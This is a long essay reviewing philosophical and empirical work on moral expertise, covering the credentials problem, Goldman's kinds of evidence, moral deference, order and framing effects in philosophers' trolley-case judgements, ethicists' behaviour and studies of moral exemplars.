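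Disagreement among philosophers does not show that moral expertise is impossible. If 80 per cent of the public holds the wrong answer, philosophers who divide evenly between the right and wrong answers are still doing much better. One of the two camps may also consist of experts. And philosophers write most about unsettled questions, so their disagreements are more visible than their agreements. Clinical ethicists agree, for instance, that patients capable of deciding may refuse all treatment, and that a relative deciding for a patient should choose what the patient would have chosen. Part of this agreement may come from learning the same professional rules. But disagreement does show that "ask the philosophers" is not enough guidance on a contested question, because someone has to decide which philosophers to ask.

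### The credentials problem

The credentials problem is the difficulty of making that decision, and Cholbi considers it insurmountable whether or not moral experts exist. His argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. To identify a moral expert, you must establish that the person's verdicts on difficult moral questions are usually right.
2. You can establish this only by judging those questions well yourself, or by using a check that does not depend on moral judgement.
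3. People who are not moral experts cannot reliably judge those questions.
4. Morality offers no check that is independent of moral judgement.
5. So people who are not moral experts cannot identify one.

Moral experts could perhaps identify each other, but Cholbi points out that they do not need anyone else's expertise. Organisers who asked an expert to make the selection would first have to identify that expert.

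The fourth premise is the most important, and Sarah McGrath has developed it in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). Moral realists believe that moral questions have independent answers, as the discovery reading assumes. If so, some people should be better than others at finding the answers, and deferring to them should be as normal as deferring to doctors. Yet most people find such deference odd. The lack of an independent check would explain this and is compatible with realism, since there could be moral facts and people who know them even if nobody else can confirm that they do.

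The third premise is too strong if it means that ordinary people can't judge anyone's moral judgement. They can judge answers to easy questions, and could reject a candidate who sees nothing wrong with torturing people for fun. Most people also know somebody whose moral advice they consider better than their own. But almost every candidate would pass a test of easy questions, so it could exclude the worst candidates without identifying the best. It would help to identify the best only if skill at easy questions carried over to difficult ones, and nobody can confirm that without already knowing the answers to the difficult ones.

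### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

People have to choose between experts in other fields as well as ethics. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice, someone with no reliable opinions on a subject, can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records. Weather forecasting is a helpful comparison with ethics, because a novice who cannot read a pressure chart can still check a forecaster's track record by seeing whether it rained.

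Novices can judge arguments more easily in ethics than in technical fields. They cannot assess most of a meteorologist's premises, so they can only watch how the debate goes. Goldman thinks it is some evidence of superior knowledge if one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, though he warns that polished speakers can give a false impression of such knowledge. Moral arguments have fewer technical premises, and anyone can consider whether a drowning child matters more than a pair of shoes. But philosophers practise answering objections for a living, and may win debates with ordinary people whether or not they are right.

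The independence that Condorcet's theorem assumes also matters when experts agree. Suppose a forecaster accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, and a novice thinks a particular claim is as likely to be true as false. If the forecaster accepts it, the novice should be 80 per cent confident that it is true. If a second, equally reliable forecaster independently accepts it, that confidence should rise to about 94 per cent. If the second merely repeats whatever the first says, it should stay at 80 per cent. Goldman shows that an expert's agreement also adds nothing if the expert is as likely to copy a colleague's errors as the colleague's correct beliefs. Forecasters can gain some independence by using different instruments. Moral philosophers gain some by criticising each other's arguments, but they read the same books and often have the same teachers. A novice who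 cannot check any of their verdicts also cannot tell how far they agree because those verdicts are true.

How far a credential can be trusted depends on who awards it. In Goldman's account, novices can verify some experts directly, then trust the people those experts train or recommend. In meteorology, novices can start by checking whether forecasts came true, but ethics has no such starting point. Singer points out in a lecture that philosophy teachers do not grade essays by whether they agree with the conclusions, so a philosophy degree certifies only good reasoning and knowledge of the debates. Goldman calls someone who has only this kind of knowledge an expert in a weak sense, which leaves open whether the person is right about the main questions.

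Bias is often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Organisers could likewise exclude candidates who stand to gain from a particular moral conclusion. Biases common to a whole field are harder to deal with. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* found that the vast majority of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it, but this view also flatters them. Emulated deliberators would all have a stake in how much the welfare of emulations counts, however the organisers chose them.

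Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2001 only an expert could know whether it was true, but on the day anyone there will be able to tell. Someone who makes many such predictions correctly must have knowledge that others lack. Forecasters are tested this way every day, but moral claims can't be, because no event will show everyone whether animals' interests count as much as people's. A 2016 post on Oxford University Press's blog defends moral philosophers' expertise but concedes that it is harder to test than expertise on a chemical compound.

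### Partial checks and Rawls's competent judges

Nobody can check a moral verdict directly, but outsiders can detect some errors in the facts and reasoning behind it. If a candidate's view of meat-eating depends on a claim about the nervous systems of fish, a biologist can say whether the claim is true. Organisers can also look for contradictions. Singer argues, for example, that people who reject racism but give extra weight to their own species are inconsistent. He acknowledges, though, that a person could resolve the inconsistency by deciding that racism is not wrong after all. Checks for factual accuracy, consistency and freedom from self-interest can exclude poor candidates, but a fanatic who was well informed, consistent and disinterested would pass all three.

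John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) gives a fuller list of the qualities that define a competent moral judge: normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world and of the facts of the case, reasonableness, and a sympathetic grasp of the interests in conflict. Reasonable people follow evidence, look for reasons on both sides, stay open to changing their minds, and try to allow for their own prejudices. Sympathy requires the judge to imagine each interest as if it were their own.

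Rawls deliberately defines competent judges without reference to their conclusions, because he wants to use their judgements as evidence for moral principles. That evidence would be worthless if he counted people as competent because they accepted those principles. He adds that ideologies do the opposite, claiming that some race, class or institution has a monopoly of truth and justice.

This definition challenges the first premise of the credentials problem, because it identifies judges by qualities that help people find things out, not by their verdicts. It also sets a threshold rather than a ranking. Rawls thinks that a competent judge need not be unusually intelligent, and that people everywhere can have the required qualities. If he is right, very many people would qualify, and organisers would still have to choose a hundred of them, possibly by lottery.

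But someone would have to judge who is open-minded and sympathetic, and Rawls admits that his tests are vague. Broad considered a similar task in 1940, when British tribunals had to decide which men refused military service out of genuine conscience. He thought it almost impossible to judge this rationally about another person. Requiring sympathy is also not fully neutral, because a judge who gives every interest the care he would give his own has already taken a position on impartiality. Whether "every interest" includes the interests of animals is one of the questions the deliberators would have to answer.

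Rawls also did not design his method for questions like theirs. He counts only judgements about actual conflicts of interest, prefers cases that are not especially difficult, and excludes any verdict on which competent judges disagree. His competent judges are therefore most useful where people already largely agree.

### Judging the past by the present

Certifiers might look to history for the track records that ethics otherwise lacks. For example, in 1958 Broad signed a letter to *The Times* supporting the repeal of the law against homosexual acts. Most British people today would count this as good judgement, ahead of its time. Certifiers could look for people who made many such judgements, or for the qualities those people shared.

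The difficulty is that we would be judging past thinkers by today's values. A certifier in 1958 who accepted the law would have counted the same letter against Broad. Judging by present values identifies good judges if those values are right, but people who shared our mistakes if they are wrong. The deliberators are supposed to find out which of our values are mistaken, and a panel chosen this way would start with a bias towards present values.

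Goldman's point about independence makes this worse. Reformers often help to bring about the change in opinion that later vindicates them, and agreement from people they persuaded is weak evidence that they were right. Agreement would be stronger evidence if later generations had examined the reformers' reasons and the best objections, or if distant societies had reached the same view independently.

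Vindication is less circular as evidence of moral expertise when the dispute depended on facts. If opponents of a reform predicted that families would collapse, and families did not collapse, the reformers were right about something anyone can check. A candidate's past forecasts could test their judgement of consequences in the same way, but could not show whether they valued those consequences correctly.

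### Taking values on an expert's word

Solving the credentials problem would let everyone know that the deliberators were moral experts, but philosophers disagree about whether the rest of humanity should then adopt moral views because the experts hold them. The debate is mainly about pure deference, in which a person knows all the relevant facts and takes only the moral verdict from someone else. Relying on a vet about whether fish feel pain is not pure deference, because the vet is trusted on a question of fact.

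Alison Hills, the best-known critic of deference, argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that mature adults have strong reasons not to defer to moral experts, because understanding matters in ethics as well as correct beliefs. She takes moral understanding to be a set of abilities, including the ability to explain why something is wrong and to apply the reasons to new cases. Someone who stops eating meat because an expert said so may be doing the right thing, but would not know whether eating eggs is also wrong. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and McGrath also argue that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action, because a person who acts on an expert's word is not responding to the reasons that make the action right.

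David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that, other things being equal, people must minimise their risk of doing wrong, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even required. If your own verdicts on a certain kind of question are right 70 per cent of the time and an expert's are right 90 per cent of the time, deferring cuts your risk of acting wrongly from 30 per cent to 10. If you refused to defer for the sake of your own understanding, you would make other people suffer for your mistakes.

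The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Howell, in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, points out that deference might almost always be the right choice and still be worse than reaching the same knowledge for oneself. *testimony and moral understanding*, a 2013 blog post, similarly replies to Hills that even if deference is often less than ideal, people would not necessarily do better to ignore reliable advice. For irreversible decisions that affect everyone, Enoch's argument seems stronger, since a serious mistake would be worse than a success that people do not fully understand. But his argument assumes that people can tell who the experts are. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, trace the suspicion of moral deference to this problem, comparing it to people's suspicion of deferring to someone no better placed to judge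 than they are.

Deliberators could reduce the problem by publishing their reasons, so that people could understand the conclusions for themselves. After centuries of subjective time, however, the reasons might be too long for outsiders to follow. Choosing the deliberators by lottery would not avoid this, because the people not drawn would still have to take the group's conclusions on trust. Even if the members once resembled them, that would not show that the conclusions were right.

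### Discovery and authorship

On the discovery reading, there may well be moral experts, but organisers may be unable to find them because of the credentials problem, and confidently choosing the wrong people could be worse than a lottery. The partial checks are still worth using because they exclude plainly ignorant or self-interested candidates without requiring anyone to rank the rest. Even if organisers could find the experts, they would still have to answer David Estlund's objection that knowing better gives no right to rule.

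On the authorship reading, expertise can only mean reasoning well, getting the facts right and understanding what others care about. The credentials problem is less severe, since the people for whom the deliberators settle values can say whether they accept the result. But Hills's objection to deference becomes harder to answer. People can be justified in taking a fact on trust from a reliable expert, but if they have to make values their own, accepting a value without understanding it may not count as holding it.

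On the authorship reading, this suggests using philosophers as advisers, whoever the deliberators are. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, gives them such a role, in which they help people make more informed choices by setting out the advantages and drawbacks of moral theories. People may still disagree about how much weight each drawback deserves. A group drawn by lot could use such advice without having to decide which philosopher was right.

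## Studies of professional philosophers' moral judgements

Singer argued that philosophical training makes people better judges of moral questions. If he is right, the improvement might show when trained and untrained people judge the same cases. Nobody can mark their answers right or wrong, so researchers test whether a change that ought to make no difference alters their verdicts.

### Testing judgement without an answer key

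These experiments can show that moral judgements are unreliable without establishing which judgements are correct. Similarly, if your bathroom scales show a different weight depending on which foot you step on first, you know they are faulty even if you have no idea what you weigh. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups and give both the same dilemma, but they change the wording for one group or show it another dilemma first. If the groups are large and their verdicts differ, the change has influenced some people's answers.

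Passing this kind of test proves much less than failing it, because resistance to irrelevant changes is at most a necessary condition of moral expertise. Judgements can be consistent but wrong, like the readings of scales that show 60 kilograms for everybody.

Studies had found that many irrelevant factors influence the moral intuitions of students and other laypeople. Some philosophers replied that these findings did not matter, because philosophy relies on the intuitions of experts. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that this "expertise defence" depends on the factual claims that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are better, at least in being less open to irrelevant influence.

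### The order of the cases

Many of the experiments use the trolley problem, a family of dilemmas that most philosophers know well. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the bystander can save the five by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave these and similar pairs of cases, in varying order, to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Most of the philosophers came from leading departments, and 91 had a doctorate in philosophy and a specialisation or competence in ethics. The table shows how many people in each group rated switching and pushing as morally equivalent.

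| Group | Switch case first | Push case first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a doctorate and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who see Push first tend to condemn pushing, and many then condemn switching as well. Those who see Switch first tend to accept switching, but they still condemn pushing afterwards. The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's, and the differences between groups in the size of this effect were no larger than chance would produce.

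The order of the cases also seemed to affect which general principles philosophers endorsed. At the end, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing is worse than switching. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 46 per cent after seeing Push first. When the order of another pair of cases influenced answers in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent, and among ethicists with doctorates they were 62 and 29 per cent.

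Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that philosophers in such cases use their skill less to apply stable principles than to find principles that justify verdicts they have already reached. That would be a drawback in deliberators, since a panel of philosophers could be swayed by the order in which it happened to discuss the cases and then justify its verdict with an impressive theory.

### Reflection and self-reported expertise

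Three years later, the same researchers tried to reduce the effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) studied 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

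Across all participants, 24 per cent rated Push and Switch as equivalent when Switch came first, and 45 per cent did so when Push came first. The researchers found no significant difference between philosophers and the others in how much order mattered. The instruction to reflect raised the median time people spent on the first case from 49 to 98 seconds and made them less likely to treat the two cases alike, but it did not reduce the influence of order.

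The expertise that philosophers reported did not detectably reduce the effect of case order on their judgements. Forty per cent said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and double effect, and 20 per cent claimed expertise on them, but neither group was detectably steadier. When the order changed, the share who rated the cases as equivalent rose from 26 to 56 per cent among professors specialising in ethics, and from 42 to 52 per cent among the other philosophers. The larger rise among the ethics specialists may be due to chance, and the subgroups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from expertise.

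The influence of order on principles did not reappear. Double effect was endorsed by 59 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch first and 62 per cent of those who saw Push or a similar case first. Only 66 philosophers matched the conditions of the original experiment and did not know the earlier research, too few to settle whether the first finding was a fluke. The researchers did find that the choice of case influenced a different principle. Some participants saw a version in which the bystander drops the man through a trapdoor instead of pushing him. Of the philosophers who saw it, 32 per cent later said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw Push. So philosophers' principles may depend on recent examples, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about their verdicts on cases.

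Researchers also disagree about whether order effects are errors. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017) argues that no plausible version of the argument that order effects make intuitions unreliable succeeds. A person might learn something from the first case that properly changes their view of the next one. Someone who has just thought about pushing a man to his death may notice that switching also kills a person who would otherwise have lived. People who saw Switch first had not yet had that thought when they rated it, and each participant rated each case only once.

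This defence has some force against the trolley results. It would fail if people who had seen all the same cases still ended up with different principles, as the 2012 experiment found but the 2015 experiment did not.

### Saving and dying

Changing the wording provides a cleaner test. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) traces the term "framing effect" to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that describing options differently can change people's choices even when the relevant information stays the same.

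In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's version of the best-known framing case, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A will save 200 for certain. Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under programme A. Under either wording, both programmes save 200 people on average.

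Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the first case they saw described people dying, and 32 per cent when it described people being saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83 and 43 per cent. A panel of philosophers like these would vote for or against the gamble depending on how the question was worded. These percentages count only the first case each person saw, so nobody had an earlier disease or accident case to learn from.

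One possible defence is that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 will die" as "at least 600". The safe programme would then really be better in one wording than in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because experts on framing should know that the numbers are exact, and because preferences moved closer to an even split when people saw a second case with the opposite wording. Perhaps seeing both wordings helped people recognise that the choice was the same. Or they may have just stuck with their earlier answer, in which case the first wording was still influencing them.

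### An effect that did not last

Not every reported bias has held up. Tobia and colleagues tested whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves. They used a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to free the rest if a visitor kills one of them. Some participants were told that they were the visitor, and others that the visitor was a man called Jim.

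Among 40 undergraduates, 19 per cent thought that they would be obliged to shoot, and 53 per cent thought that Jim would be. Among 62 philosophers, 36 per cent thought that they would be obliged to shoot, and 9 per cent thought that Jim would be. In a trolley case given to 49 philosophers, 89 per cent thought it permissible to throw the switch themselves, and 64 per cent thought it permissible for someone else to do so. In an earlier study, undergraduates were more likely to think it permissible for someone else than for themselves.

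This apparent finding, that training reversed a bias without removing it, came from tiny samples. In the villagers case, the philosophers' percentages represent only about thirteen people who said yes. A later, much larger experiment by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann suggests that there is probably no such effect in either group, and another attempt to replicate it also failed.

Later research has also cast doubt on other surprising findings about moral judgement. In a 2025 post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Joshua Knobe concludes from this research that subtle changes in a person's surroundings do not radically shift moral judgement. He also concludes that priming effects do not occur, although earlier experiments had appeared to show that a dirty desk or a clean smell could change people's moral views. The effect of describing the same outcome as lives saved or lives lost has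 held up much better, including among philosophers.

### Five framing effects

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), Horvath and Wiegmann tested a wider range of influences on expert ethicists and laypeople, and registered their plan in advance. Each participant judged five scenarios, either all worded to encourage agreement with a moral claim or all to discourage it.

In one scenario, a shark is swimming towards five swimmers. Carl, who is standing on a pier, can save them by making loud noises that draw the shark towards him, but it will then kill a fisherman in its path. Both versions describe the facts in the same way. They differ only in the claim that participants had to rate:

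- Saving version: "Carl should make loud noises, which will result in the five swimmers being saved."
- Killing version: the same sentence, ending in "the fisherman being killed".

The other scenarios tested the effects of certain versus risky outcomes, acting versus observing, and adding an irrelevant option. They also tested "mental accounting", in which people treat the same loss differently depending on what they group it with.

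With all five scenarios combined, the wording influenced both groups. The effect was smaller among ethicists, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. When each scenario was analysed separately, only the contrast between certain and risky outcomes clearly affected the ethicists. It also affected laypeople, as did the wording of the shark case.

Horvath and Wiegmann take the shark result as a real advantage for ethicists. They may be right, but an effect that is significant in one group and not in another does not show that the groups differ. In the discussion below their summary, they acknowledge that the shark result would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests, though they would still bet on it replicating. Even if it does, they think it gives the expertise defence little support, because nobody could have predicted without experiments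 which biases ethicists would resist.

### What changes during training

Comparing professional philosophers with laypeople cannot show what training does, since people who become philosophers may have been different to begin with. Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel, of the University of Warsaw, avoided this problem by following philosophy undergraduates and a comparison group for three and a half years. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (2023) gives their account of the results.

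The philosophy students changed their answers about two thought experiments around the time of a compulsory second-year ethics course. In one, you wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. The other is about whether a person can be responsible for an act when they could not have done otherwise. The students' answers about the experience machine, which would give you a perfectly pleasant but unreal life, did not change.

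The researchers conclude that if training builds any skill in judging cases, the skill is very specific, and may affect only some of the judgements within a single field. This matters because the simulations of problem-solving groups left open whether skill at one moral problem carries over to the next. If training in ethics improves judgement about the violinist but not about the experience machine, there is less reason to expect it to help with a question that no course has covered, such as how much copies of a mind should count. The changes in the students' judgements might not be improvements either, since the students may only have learned what philosophers usually say about the violinist.

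Philosophers can still be skilled reasoners. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on short mathematical problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. Answers to these tasks can be scored against a standard. The research is evidence that philosophers have skill in reasoning, which is one of the things people call moral expertise, but it doesn't show that this skill makes their moral verdicts steadier.

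### What philosophers believe about themselves

Most philosophers are more confident in their profession's moral expertise than these experiments justify. In Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan's global survey, *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, respondents widely agreed that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems, but were more divided over whether they are also better at judging them. Most believed philosophers are better at both, and commonly saw the two abilities as linked.

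Moral philosophers and philosophers who advise public bodies tended to rate philosophers' judgement more highly, while those in the analytic tradition tended to rate it lower. The philosopher Brian Leiter quoted this finding in Leiter Reports' *An empirical study of philosophers' views about "moral expertise"* (2021) and thought it suggested that moral philosophers are prone to self-serving assessments. Sceptics may have motives of their own, however. *Liberal-democratic values and philosophers' beliefs about moral expertise* (2023), which extends the same survey, found that philosophers doubted moral expertise more in societies with stronger support for liberal-democratic values. It suggests that this is because some philosophers start from the idea that nobody should have special moral authority and conclude that nobody has special moral ability. Organisers may therefore have no more reason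 to rely on philosophers' doubts about moral expertise than on their confidence in it.

Surveys are more informative about philosophers' moral views. In the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, roughly a third of respondents favoured each of the three main families of moral theory: consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes; deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best outcome; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Outside a few countries, the survey covered only philosophers who publish in English.

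These divisions affect verdicts on cases. According to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Cushman and Schwitzgebel found that among 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, consequentialists were more likely than the others to endorse harming one person to save several. Philosophers' verdicts therefore reflect lasting commitments as well as wording and order.

### From quick verdicts to long deliberation

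The deliberators would work very differently from the people in these experiments. Even the participants told to reflect typically spent only about a minute and a half on the first case, alone. Philosophers usually defend a position over years, against critics who reword the same case. Such debate might remove the effects of order and wording or make them permanent.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka raised the second possibility in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. He had earlier suggested that moral philosophers accept turning the trolley in certain variants where the side track loops back towards the five because the profession first met those variants alongside the ordinary Switch case. When he showed students a Push-like case first, most of those who gave an opinion thought it wrong to turn the trolley in a looping variant. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary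 look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's final view. This is weak but encouraging evidence that order has little effect on views reached through long argument, and it is more relevant to the deliberators than evidence from quick judgements.

The philosophers tested were also ordinary members of their profession, whereas organisers would presumably look for its best. Schwitzgebel and Cushman would not expect the order of the cases to change the mind of Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the trolley problem, but they have yet to find evidence that any level of expertise gives this protection. The comparison groups were unrepresentative too, since many of the non-philosophers had doctorates. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a random sample of humanity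 would compare with a carefully chosen panel. They do count against choosing people merely because they are professional philosophers, if the aim is steadier judgements about cases.

In *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise*, Niv proposes asking under which conditions philosophers successfully use their expertise, rather than whether they are moral experts. Psychologists already treat expertise in other fields as dependent on conditions. A chess master may excel in a long game of chess but be ordinary at a different game with similar pieces. For philosophers, the relevant conditions might include time, familiar subject matter, critics from rival schools, or seeing a question in several wordings before answering.

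Researchers could test these conditions separately. For example, they could give the same philosophers a problem twice, a year apart and in different words, with a seminar in between, and do the same with people drawn by lot. If the seminar improved both groups' consistency equally, the benefit would come from the process and organisers could use a lottery. More consistent answers might still be wrong, as Schwitzgebel warns in discussing whether knowing about order effects would improve philosophers' judgements. Researchers would also have to specify the favourable conditions beforehand, because otherwise a defender of expertise could blame any failure on the conditions.

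## Records and tests of wisdom: saints, ethicists' conduct and people with a record of good judgement

A certifier would probably look first at how a candidate has lived, rather than at the kind of judgements philosophers make about invented problems such as trolley cases. Organisers could measure whether candidates behave unusually well, are widely admired, do well in interviews about life's hard problems, or have often been right about the future. They would also need to know how closely each measure is connected to good moral judgement, and how much of a candidate's score comes from agreeing with the scorer.

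### How ethics professors behave

If studying ethics made people better, organisers could treat a career in the subject as a rough sign of a good life. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments, at universities in five American states. The professors first rated how good or bad various acts were, then reported their own behaviour. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011), an earlier manuscript of the study, gives a response rate of 58 per cent. The online version of the survey had no back button, so respondents could not change their moral ratings after reporting what they had done.

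Some of the figures below come from this survey, and others come from *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust's (2014) review of all their research on the subject.

| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
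| Gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Replied to emails that appeared to come from students | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Average conduct score out of 7 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only slightly less likely to have eaten it the night before. They also had the most demanding opinions on charity, but gave about as much as professors outside philosophy. The correlation between how much professors thought people should give and how much they gave themselves was weaker among ethicists (0.33) than among professors outside philosophy (0.62).

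The conduct score gives one point for each of seven kinds of behaviour, such as voting, keeping in touch with one's mother and being an organ donor. Ethicists' scores were no more spread out than those of the other groups. This is evidence against a suggestion Schwitzgebel and Rust had sometimes heard, that some ethicists are unusually good and others unusually bad, which would leave their average unchanged.

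Schwitzgebel and Rust's review combined 17 measures, many of which did not rely on self-report. They had counted the cups people left behind at philosophy conferences, listened for slamming doors, and checked who had paid the registration fee. On average, ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1 per cent of the time, and other philosophers 31.0 per cent. Ethicists did worse on one of the few measures that showed a clear difference. Of the relatively obscure ethics books that were off the shelf in leading academic libraries, 8.5 per cent were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of similar books in other areas of philosophy.

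These are mostly small matters. Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that they have not measured whether ethicists speak more gently to their children or resist false ideologies better. Resisting false ideologies would matter far more in a deliberator than tidiness.

Their results also suggest that a certifier will learn very little by asking candidates how well they behave. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and who received all three of the researchers' made-up messages, only 31 per cent answered all three. Some said later that they had been thinking only of students whose names they recognised. Across the whole sample, what professors said about their replies predicted about 2 per cent of the variation in their actual replies.

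### Whether bad conduct means bad judgement

Deliberators have to reach good conclusions, which is different from living by them. Schwitzgebel and Rust describe several possible effects of philosophical reflection, with different implications for choosing a panel. Reflection might reveal moral truths and also improve behaviour, but the evidence counts against this. It might reveal truths that people then fail to act on, in which case ethicists would be good deliberators despite not living by their conclusions. It might have no effect. Or people might use it to justify what they already do, which would make ethicists worse deliberators than other people.

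If ethicists mainly used reflection to justify themselves, their opinions should match their conduct unusually well. The match was unusually good on voting but unusually poor on charity. If eating meat is wrong, the figures on meat look more like a case of people discovering this and failing to act on it. If it isn't wrong, the same figures show that training leads people into a mistake. We can't tell which explanation is right from what the professors eat.

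Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022) summarises their study and presents new results from mainland China. The German-speaking ethicists behaved no better than other academics on almost every issue, and on some issues they and other philosophers had more lenient opinions. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists had stricter views and also reported eating less meat. Even there, the difference between the American and European samples was much larger than the difference between ethicists and their colleagues.

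In China, Hou and colleagues found few differences between the groups. Ethicists were more likely to pay their academic societies' membership fees and judged meat-eating more strictly, although three-quarters of all respondents considered it morally neutral. Only 368 of the 4,482 professors the researchers contacted replied, about 8 per cent, and ethicists replied nearly three times as often as the others. This sample is therefore weaker evidence than the American one. The ethicists agreed strongly that philosophical reflection improves behaviour, rating the idea 7.6 on a scale of 1 to 9.

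Hou and colleagues point out that all these surveys test the effect of being an ethicist, not of reflection. Nobody knows how much more ethicists reflect on their own lives than other people do, so the surveys leave open whether centuries of reflection would change the deliberators. But they do show that a university post in ethics is no evidence of good character, so organisers who want exemplars have to look for them individually.

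### Choosing exemplars by nomination

The psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon did this in *Some Do Care* (1992), one of the best-known studies of moral exemplars. They consulted about twenty scholars and religious thinkers with varied political and religious views, who helped them write the criteria and then nominated people who met them. A nominee had to show:

- a lasting commitment to moral ideals that included respect for humanity in general, or lasting evidence of virtue
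- consistency between ideals and actions
- willingness to risk self-interest for moral values
- a tendency to inspire others to moral action
- humility about their own importance.

Colby and Damon interviewed 23 Americans for *Some Do Care*. According to Publishers Weekly's review, the five they profile most fully came from very different educational, social and ethnic backgrounds. Spirituality & Practice lists the five, including Suzie Valadez, who spent years feeding and clothing poor Mexicans and arranging medical care for them; Virginia Durr, a civil rights activist in the American South; and Jack Coleman, a former college president.

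These people seem admirable by almost any standard, but the method selected them for commitment, courage and influence. None of the criteria required a nominee to be right about a question on which thoughtful people disagree. The criteria also contained some moral conclusions. For instance, someone who devoted their life to animals and thought little of humanity would have had trouble meeting the first criterion. The same people helped write the criteria and chose the nominees, so any blind spot they shared could have affected both.

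Colby and Damon also gave their exemplars a standard interview used to score the sophistication of moral reasoning. About half scored at the level typical of ordinary adults. Many were very certain about what they had to do and spent little time agonising over it. Such certainty probably helps someone who runs a mission for the poor, but it could hinder someone trying to find out which of humanity's values are mistaken. The study had no comparison group, as Walker (2006) notes, so it is also unclear how unusual these traits are.

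### Admiration and the case against saints

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's theory of moral exemplars would make nomination much easier to defend. In *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017), she argues that people identify good persons through admiration and only afterwards work out what goodness consists of. She compares this to how people could point to a lake and use "water" to mean whatever that stuff was, long before anyone knew it was H₂O. Similarly, people can point to an exemplar, use "a good person" to mean someone like that, and study exemplars to learn what makes them good. Admiration can be mistaken, so Zagzebski relies on admiration that survives reflection.

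If she is right, people need no moral theory to find the good, and the credentials problem becomes less serious. But chemists could test clear liquids and discover that some were not water. When two people still admire different exemplars after reflecting, they have only further reflection and admiration to settle the matter.

Psychologists have found that people agree a good deal about who is morally exceptional. They tend to name those who are compassionate, honest, fair and self-controlled, and liberals and conservatives differ less than one might expect in judging famous figures. But people also give more favourable ratings to those who share their values and make similar decisions. Admiration may therefore be a fairly good sign of kindness, but on contested questions it partly reflects agreement with the admirer.

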